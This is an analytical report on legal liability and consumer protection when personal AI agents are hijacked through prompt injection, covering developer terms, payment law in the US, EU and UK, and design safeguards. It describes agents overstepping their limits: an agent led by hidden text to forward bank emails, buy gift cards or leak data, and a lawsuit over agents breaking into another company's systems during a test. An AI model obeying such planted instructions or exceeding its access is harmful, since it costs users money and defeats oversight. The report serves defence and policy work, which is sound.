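Someone who upgraded to try an agent may have paid for only a month or two. OpenAI's liability to a new ChatGPT Plus subscriber would be capped at $100.

The caps matter only if a subscriber first establishes that the developer owes her something. Anthropic's terms exclude all damages, direct or indirect, as far as the law allows, and the cap applies to whatever liability remains. OpenAI excludes indirect losses and could argue that money stolen by a third party is an indirect loss.

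### European terms

Consumers in Europe have stronger contracts, mainly because mandatory law limits the liability a developer can exclude. In an undated version of its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care and sets no cap on its liability to consumers. It accepts responsibility for losses it causes that were reasonably foreseeable when the contract began. OpenAI has published warnings about prompt injection, so it would struggle to argue that the hijacking of an agent was unforeseeable. A subscriber would still have to show that OpenAI caused the loss.

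These protections shrink if the subscriber uses ChatGPT for work, because OpenAI then brings back the cap of 12 months' fees or $100, along with California law and courts. A freelance translator in Lyon who pays for Plus and uses a dot to send invoices could therefore have a contract much like an American's.

Anthropic's terms for the European Economic Area cap its liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater, except where the law forbids a limit. Consumers can sue in their local courts. Anthropic also prohibits business use and accepts no liability for lost profits, though many people buy their own AI subscriptions largely for work.

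*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six made users, not the provider, liable for the AI's output. None explained how users could control that output well enough to take responsibility for it.

The researchers argued that such terms may be unfair under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive. Under the directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. A user controls only her request, while the provider controls the model, its training and the hidden instructions sent with each request. The argument is even stronger for a hijacked agent, because a stranger wrote the instruction that caused the loss.

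No court has endorsed this analysis of the six contracts, and Pandit and colleagues examined what the documents contained, not how the companies handle complaints. Even so, a clause might not bind a European subscriber just because she clicked "accept".

### Her bank

In the United States, the subscriber's best chance of recovering the money is through her bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, limit consumers' losses when someone takes money from their accounts electronically without permission.

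If the transfer counts as unauthorized, she should lose at most $50 of the $2,000. The limit rises to $500 if she knows someone has stolen her card or login details, waits more than two business days to report it, and loses more money that the bank could have saved. Once 60 days have passed since the statement that first shows a theft, she can be fully liable for further thefts that an earlier report would have prevented. A hijacked agent may make more transfers, so she should report the first one quickly.

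The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take 45 days, or longer in some cases, if it provisionally returns the money. It can't refuse a refund merely because she was careless. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized.

The hard question is whether she authorized the payment by giving the dot access. Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that meets three conditions:

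1. Somebody other than the consumer started it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer got no benefit from it.

The exception is when a consumer gives somebody the means to use her account. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even when the person goes beyond what she allowed, so if she gives her brother her debit card to buy groceries and he buys a television, she is liable for it.

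The bank could compare the dot to the brother, because she gave it access, it exceeded her instructions, and she hadn't told the bank to block it. But Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and a dot is neither. The bank would have to argue either that she gave access to OpenAI, which runs the dot, or that the dot was only her tool, so she made the payment herself.

She would answer that the criminal started the transfer. She gave him nothing, and he used the dot much as a thief might use malicious software on her laptop. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief got the consumer's login details from her by fraud. That helps her by analogy, but it doesn't settle the case, because the criminal never had her password himself and instead tricked software that had it.

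The result depends on whether the agent counts as a "tool" or a "helper", and Congress wrote the law in 1978 without either kind of software in mind. If someone hijacked the agent, the subscriber seems to have the better argument, since treating a stranger's instruction as hers would stretch the idea of authority a long way. The bank also has a reasonable case, particularly if its terms told customers not to share their passwords.

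Her position is much weaker if nobody attacked the dot and it paid the wrong person by mistake. There would be no thief to blame, and the bank could cite the rule about helpers who exceed their authority. Whether she loses $50 or $2,000 could therefore depend on what caused the error, and she may have trouble proving the cause. OpenAI holds most of the technical evidence, including the full text the dot read before it acted.

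OpenAI's clause making her responsible for transactions shouldn't decide her claim against the bank. The Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights under it in any agreement, including one with a software company.

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the same thing happened to a landscaping firm's business account, state law would usually apply instead. The firm could have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the bank had followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to. At a larger company, the employer, not the employee whose agent made the payment, would usually bear the loss.

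### A shop

Suppose the hijacked dot uses a credit card to buy $2,000 of gift cards from an honest shop and sends the codes to the criminal. Federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. But a purchase can count as authorized if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder's own conduct made the buyer seem entitled to use the card. If the order came from the subscriber's signed-in account and used her saved card, the shop would say it had no reason to doubt the order.

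The shop could also argue that she made a binding contract. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which electronic agents can form contracts even if no person reviews what they do. Legislators had simpler software in mind, such as automatic ordering systems, and the law doesn't clearly resolve what happens when a criminal takes control of an agent.

If the card issuer accepts that the purchase was fraudulent, it may reverse the payment. The shop can then lose both the $2,000 and the gift cards, unless the card network's rules leave the loss with the issuer. The reversal would protect the subscriber by moving the loss to a business that had no part in choosing the agent.

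The shop might then seek compensation from OpenAI. For merchants that supply product listings to ChatGPT, the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's liability at $1,000, half of this loss. A shop that never signed a contract with OpenAI wouldn't be subject to that cap, but it would have to find a legal basis for its claim.

### OpenAI

If the bank refuses to refund the transfer, the subscriber can claim against OpenAI for breach of contract or negligence. Both claims are hard to win. OpenAI didn't promise that a dot would be error-free, and one successful attack doesn't prove that its safeguards were unreasonable. US courts often refuse to award negligence damages when the victim lost only money.

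Even if a subscriber won her case, the contract would limit her damages to $240 after a year on Plus. California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and the state's courts may refuse to enforce limits in cases of gross negligence. To avoid the cap on these grounds, she would need strong evidence, such as records showing that OpenAI knew of a specific flaw and left the feature running.

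| What happens | What the subscriber loses |
|---|---|
| The bank treats the transfer as unauthorized | $50 at most |
| The bank refuses, and OpenAI pays up to the cap | $1,760 |
| The bank and OpenAI both refuse | $2,000 |

She would also have to spend time on the claim. Many people would give up after the bank's refusal, because the most they could expect from OpenAI might not cover an hour with a lawyer.

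### Payments in the EU and the UK

A European bank would face the same question of consent, but it would be harder for a hijacked agent to make the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, most online payments require strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. For a remote payment, the bank must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the approval works only for that payment.

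A dot that had a password but no access to the customer's phone usually couldn't complete this step. Some payments are exempt, such as small ones and those to payees the customer has already marked as trusted. An agent that could also read the customer's text messages might find the bank's code there. Giving one agent access to both the bank account and the messages removes much of the benefit of the second check.

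If a payment goes through without the customer's consent, the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. She bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank can't prove consent or gross negligence just by showing that somebody used the right login. But it could argue that letting an AI agent handle both her password and her security codes was grossly negligent.

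The UK has similar rules, with a £35 limit. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a payment themselves. Refunds are capped at £85,000, and banks can deduct up to £100 and reject some claims where the customer was grossly negligent. The rule covers domestic bank transfers by individuals, charities and very small firms. The five-person landscaping firm would probably qualify, whereas a similar US firm couldn't rely on Regulation E.

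The two UK rules might not cover a payment made by a hijacked agent. A bank might argue that the payment was authorized because the customer had let the agent pay bills. It might then argue that the rule for tricked customers doesn't apply either, because the criminal tricked the agent and not the customer. Neither rule mentions agents, although it would be odd to refund customers who were tricked themselves but not those whose agents were tricked.

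### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It could also cover an agent released earlier if the agent is substantially modified after that date, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. Developers update agents constantly, so the directive may cover many existing ones before long, but courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

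Liability under the directive doesn't depend on negligence. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning.

These things are hard to prove about an AI system from outside, so the directive helps claimants. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

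The company's liability doesn't shrink because a criminal exploited the defect, so a developer can't put all the blame for a prompt injection on the attacker. A court can still reduce compensation if the victim's carelessness contributed to the loss. A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although countries may restrict that defense. The argument would be weak for prompt injection in general, which developers have discussed publicly for years.

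But the directive probably wouldn't cover the stolen $2,000. It compensates people for three kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

A financial loss counts only if it results from one of these. A leak of private data doesn't count, and falls under data protection law instead. A subscriber could claim the cost of recovering family photographs that an agent deleted, but she would need another legal basis for a claim if the agent had copied them to a stranger.

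The exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for objects. A laptop used both for work and at home is covered, because only property used exclusively for work is excluded, but a freelancer's client files are not covered, even if she keeps them on the same laptop as her holiday pictures.

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive. It is meant to protect people who can't inspect a product's design or negotiate over who bears the risk. Companies are supposed to deal with their business losses through contracts and insurance. That makes sense for a bank buying ChatGPT Enterprise, but less sense for a small firm that has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

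Developers can't use their terms to exclude or cap these claims, so Anthropic's limit of €100 or six months' fees would not apply to a loss that the directive covers.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, leaving parliament a year to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, subscribers there would have to rely on its older law, because a person generally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive. Courts should interpret that older law in line with the directive as far as they can.

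### AB 316 and consumer regulators

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore couldn't answer the subscriber's claim by saying that the dot made its own decision.

The law doesn't make OpenAI automatically liable. The company can still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 also applies to people who use AI. If the subscriber's hijacked dot defrauded her neighbor and he sued her, she couldn't defend herself by saying the dot acted autonomously either, though she could argue that she had taken reasonable care.

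The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took a similar view in guidance for businesses in March 2026. A business that uses an AI agent to deal with customers is responsible for what the agent does, even if another company supplied it. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

That guidance helps people who deal with a company's agent more than people who subscribe to their own. But developers sell to consumers, so they are subject to the ordinary rules against misleading advertising. If a developer advertised an agent as a safe way to pay bills while its terms told users not to rely on it, a regulator could ask whether the advertisement was misleading. The risk clauses would be a poor defense, since most customers never read them.

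California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over agents that broke into another company's systems during a test, not over losses on a subscriber's account.

### Insurance

A company can insure against some of the losses its contracts leave it with, but insurers have begun to limit that cover for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. With the broadest one added to a general liability policy, the insurer doesn't have to pay for injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors.

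These exclusions don't apply to every policy. A stolen $2,000 would more often fall under crime or cyber insurance, where coverage may depend on whether a criminal broke into a system or deceived an employee. A hijacked agent doesn't clearly fit either case. Some insurers also sell policies specifically for AI failures.

A large company may employ someone to compare these policies, but a small firm might discover an exclusion only after making a claim. Individuals need liability insurance less for their own stolen money, because payment law partly protects them. But they may have no cover for harder cases, such as when an agent pays the wrong person without having been attacked.

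### Does starting with consumers lower a developer's exposure?

Small liability caps and scattered losses suggest that OpenAI would pay for little of the damage. Suppose one attack takes $2,000 from each of 10,000 ChatGPT Plus subscribers, or $20 million in total, and their banks refuse to reimburse them. With liability capped at $240 per subscriber, OpenAI would owe at most $2.4 million. If only one subscriber in 20 pursued a claim, that maximum would fall to $120,000.

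The caps alone don't explain the difference. A company that lost $20 million and paid OpenAI $1 million a year could recover at most $1 million under its cap, a smaller share of its loss than the subscribers could recover. But most subscribers wouldn't pursue $240, while the company would have lawyers and a strong reason to look for an exception to the cap. It could also threaten to take its business elsewhere.

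OpenAI's dispute rules reinforce this by preventing subscribers from joining a class action. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days of each other, OpenAI has the arbitration provider handle them in batches of up to 50. The 500 people in the example would make ten batches, which is cheaper for OpenAI than 500 separate cases. Batching also makes it more practical for a law firm to represent them.

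Other facts count against the idea that AI companies release agents to individuals first mainly to limit their legal exposure. Anthropic's business terms prohibit class actions, but its US consumer terms don't. If limiting exposure were the main reason, we would expect the consumer terms to have the stricter clause. In Europe, OpenAI's consumer terms have no cap on liability, and approved consumer organizations can sue on behalf of large groups.

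The caps also don't bind people who never agreed to them. A neighbor who loses money to a hijacked agent's email can sue regardless of the subscriber's contract. If banks have to refund thousands of customers, they may try to recover the money from developers, and they have the resources to do it. They would still need a valid claim of their own, because a claim taken over from a customer would usually be subject to the customer's cap.

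The launch of dots excluded European Pro subscribers, which fits the idea that strong consumer law discourages early release to individuals. But privacy and competition rules could explain the exclusion just as well, and Anthropic's launches show no such pattern.

Releasing agents to individuals first therefore probably lowers what a developer can expect to pay for many small losses in the United States. It protects the developer much less in Europe, or anywhere an agent harms someone other than its user. No developer has given liability as a reason for the release order, and it is probably not the main motive, because developers' contracts differ.

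## What would protect individuals without ending early access?

An American on ChatGPT Plus can expect little compensation from OpenAI after a loss. Developers could prevent some losses by changing how they release agents, and most of these changes would still let individuals get access first.

### Safer defaults

Many people never change default settings, so those settings are the safest place to limit an agent. An agent could start signed out of every website and get access only when a task requires it. ChatGPT agent worked roughly this way in 2025, with users signing in to each site themselves.

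Permissions could be narrower too. In the garden center example, the subscriber's agent needs to send one email but doesn't need to read her inbox. Google lets apps request permission to send from Gmail without reading it, but ChatGPT's Gmail permission covers both. With send-only access, the hidden text couldn't make the agent forward the bank's message, because the agent couldn't open that message. An attacker could still use the agent to send spam in her name.

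Codex is one example of how an individual can limit an agent's web access without blocking it entirely. According to OpenAI, a programmer who turns on internet access can list the sites Codex may reach and choose which kinds of web request it may make. Allowing only requests that fetch pages would stop an agent from submitting most forms, but the agent could still leak stolen data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches.

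Asking the user to approve purchases may not be enough, since about a third of one group in Yan's study approved a purchase they hadn't asked for. A stricter default would block all purchases while the user is away unless she has named a shop and set a limit, such as $60 a week at one supermarket. She could then lose at most $60 a week on these purchases, even if she approved them carelessly.

These defaults make agents less convenient. An agent that starts signed out can't chase a refund overnight unless its owner remembered to sign it in. The main objection is that people will switch the limits off, as most Claude Code users have done at some point with permission prompts. But someone who loosens the limit on her calendar may keep the one on her bank account.

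### Protective settings on launch day

Organizations got Claude in Chrome and the controls for it on the same day, while individuals had ChatGPT agent for almost eleven months before they got Lockdown Mode.

OpenAI could probably have given individuals a basic version of the mode sooner. A personal account needs only a switch in the security settings, not the roles and app controls administrators use. When OpenAI launched the mode for organizations in February 2026, it promised a consumer version "in the coming months" without explaining the wait.

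A developer could commit to releasing a feature that can send data out only when everyone who gets it also gets a setting to restrict it. This would delay some launches, because the developer would have to build and test the setting first. It's fair to object to delaying a launch for everyone when most users may not need the setting and could leave it off. But if the setting arrives months after the feature, people with sensitive data can't use it to protect themselves in the meantime.

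Warnings are easier to provide than stronger protections, but they protect subscribers less. OpenAI plans to remove each of its "Elevated Risk" labels once it decides that better safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use. It hasn't named an attack rate or any other test for that decision. If it published a test, subscribers could tell whether a label disappeared because the feature had improved.

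### A readable history and an undo function

After the garden center attack, a useful history would show that the agent read one web page and one email from the bank, then sent two emails, one of them to an unfamiliar address. The subscriber had asked for only one email, so she would have a good chance of noticing the extra one.

The agent's software should build this list from the actions it carried out. If the model wrote the list, an attacker who had hijacked the model could tell it to leave out the stolen message.

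Undo functions already exist in ordinary software. Gmail can hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. That is too short for an agent that works at night, but the agent could hold messages to unfamiliar addresses until its owner next opens the app. It could also move deleted files to a trash folder it has no permission to empty. Both measures would help with ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

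Some actions can't be undone, such as a completed bank transfer or an email somebody has already read. Holding messages also delays urgent ones, and a detailed history gives a thief more to steal.

Many people won't read the history, which is the strongest argument against relying on it. They could still use it later as evidence in a dispute with a bank over what caused a payment.

### Pilots with a published threshold

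A capped pilot limits how many people an unfinished agent can harm. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of users, times the average number of attacks each user's agent reads, times the share of attacks that work.

Suppose each user's agent in a pilot reads ten attacks, and 10.7% of the attacks succeed, as in Anthropic's test of its original Chrome safeguards. A pilot with 1,000 users would have 1,070 successful attacks, and one with 10,000 users would have 10,700. To keep the larger pilot's total at 1,070, the success rate would have to fall to 1.07%. Anthropic's improved safeguards lowered it to 2.0% in the same test, which would still mean 2,000 successful attacks among 10,000 users.

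Keeping total risk constant as a pilot grows is a strict standard, because a larger pilot also helps more people. Individual testers care about their own risk, which doesn't rise just because others join. But a larger group is a more attractive target, so each agent may face more attacks.

Claude in Chrome is the closest example in use. Anthropic's release notes don't give an attack rate that it had to reach before raising the cap from 1,000 users to 10,000. Anthropic usually announced new abilities along with wider access. The first 10,000 users got longer workflows that continued when they switched tabs, and the rest of the waiting list got an agent that could work across several tabs at once.

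A better pilot would publish its cap, test and threshold before it began, and add major abilities only after the agent had passed. An outside tester should supply new attacks each time, because Gray Swan's tests of Opus 5 showed that a model can resist an old attacker and still fail against a better one.

Individuals would wait longer under this system, and a developer that followed it could lose customers to one that didn't. The threshold would also be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows how many attacks a typical subscriber's agent faces. But it would still give outsiders a way to check a developer's decision to expand access.

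### Managed accounts first

Developers could instead start with companies that have logs, site limits and a security team, as Anthropic did with Claude's memory feature. For agents, individuals could wait much longer than the six weeks they waited for memory. If Anthropic had held Cowork back from individuals until companies could collect full session records, Max subscribers would have waited six or seven months for a compliance feature most of them would never use. Somebody whose arthritis makes typing painful would have gone without a useful tool in the meantime.

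Developers would also lose a source of real-world testing. A cautious company starts with a few employees and a short list of trusted sites, as Anthropic recommends for Claude in Chrome. Such a trial would leave out many of the shopping sites, school websites and badly designed booking forms that people use at home, so some faults would appear only after the consumer release.

This order makes sense for a model that could seriously harm outsiders, such as Claude Mythos. It is a poor general rule for personal agents, because a breach at a company can harm many more people.

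### The Cyber Resilience Act

These measures are mostly voluntary for developers, but some will become legal duties in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Products must come with "a secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset them to their original state.

A business can agree to different settings for a product made specially for it, but the act has no such exception for consumers. OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it launched dots, which were off by default for Enterprise but ready for Pro subscribers to use.

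The act also supports an action history by requiring products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, though users can opt out. It doesn't require products to make that record easy to read or to offer an undo function for an agent's actions.

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers now have 24 hours to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They must also inform affected users, which matters most to people with no security team to warn them.

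A real prompt injection attack could trigger this duty. The act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include an agent's tendency to follow hidden instructions. But the act also requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, which might ban every current agent if read literally. Regulators will probably be more flexible, because this requirement depends on an assessment of each product's risks. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the act isn't binding.

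Agents on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless the developer substantially modifies them after that date. A new feature can count as a substantial modification if it increases the security risk, so an agent that became able to use signed-in websites could lose its exemption. The reporting duties also apply to older products, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out.

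A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A subscriber who lost money wouldn't receive any of the fine.

### How the act treats browsers

The act classes browsers as "important" products, which face stricter checks. The official description, reproduced in Springlex's *Important products with digital elements* (2025), names "browsers with AI agent integration". Developers can assess such a browser themselves only if they follow an approved standard that covers the requirements. If the standard leaves any requirements out, an outside body has to assess those.

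ETSI, a European standards organization, is writing the browser standard. Its April draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for web browsers* (2026), included browsers with agents but listed two of their risks as untreated: leaking information to or between websites, and taking actions the user didn't want. ETSI explained that such standards should contain established solutions and avoid areas that are still changing quickly.

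The April text was an interim draft. The final draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), was in an approval process from 10 August to 10 November. Browsers with agents are still in scope, according to EVS's *prEN 304 617 V1.0.0*. If the published standard leaves the same gap, these browsers will probably need an outside assessment, but the assessor will have no agreed test for the risks that matter most.

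A product's category depends on its main purpose, as HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains, so agents with similar powers could face different checks.

| Product | Likely treatment under the act |
|---|---|
| Browser with a built-in agent, such as Comet | Important product, with outside assessment of anything an approved standard doesn't cover |
| Chat app that contains a browser | Ordinary product, which the developer can assess itself |
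| Cloud computer that an agent uses through the developer's app | Covered as part of the app |
| Agent available only on a website | Probably outside the act, but possibly under the EU's security rules for cloud services |
| Test version, clearly marked | Exempt from full compliance for a limited testing period |

OpenAI moved from the first row toward the second when it replaced Atlas with its desktop app and a browser extension. The change could let it avoid an outside assessment, though the company may have had other reasons.

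The exemption for test versions preserves early access. The European Union expects developers to assess the risks before releasing unfinished software and to meet the security requirements as far as possible. They may offer it only for as long as they need to test it and gather feedback. Exactly a year passed between Claude in Chrome's pilot and its general release, and for most of that time every paying subscriber could use it. If a developer did the same after December 2027, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the developer was still testing the software.

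### Secure by design in the United States

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, promotes a similar idea without the force of law. In its "secure by design" guidance, CISA asks software makers to sell products that are safe from the start and to include basic protections, such as two-step sign-in and security logs, at no extra cost.

Companies that sign CISA's voluntary *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort to make progress on a set of goals within a year, but the pledge is not legally binding. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* reports 367 signers. That shows wide support, but a company can sign without changing anything about its agents.

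Lockdown Mode now meets the no-extra-cost principle, because people with free accounts can use it. OpenAI's compliance logs don't meet it. A subscriber has no use for a data feed built for corporate monitoring tools, but under the same principle she would still be entitled to a clear record of what her agent did.

### Places that waited

Regional delays could show whether waiting makes agents safer. Google's Gemini Spark is the best-documented example. Subscribers in Japan and Canada waited eight weeks for it, until 14 July 2026, and those in most of Europe and in Nigeria waited longer.

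Google gave no reason in its release log. European regulation may be one factor, but it can't explain the exclusion of Nigeria or the earlier delays in Canada and Japan. Language support may explain part of the pattern, because Google added all of the Gemini app's languages on the day it expanded access.

The version of Spark that reached Japan could do more than the one Google first released. By then, it could connect to Dropbox, Instacart and apps that users added themselves, and on 14 July it became able to edit shared documents. The closest thing to a new safeguard in the log is a 13 July change that gave users more detail when Spark needed their input. Subscribers who waited started with a more powerful agent, and the public record shows little sign that they were better protected, though Google may have strengthened its defenses without announcing it.

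To find out whether the delay helped, Google could compare security incidents during each country's first month with Spark. It would have to allow for differences in language, in the apps people connected and in how often criminals targeted users. The delay alone doesn't show that people who got the agent later were safer.
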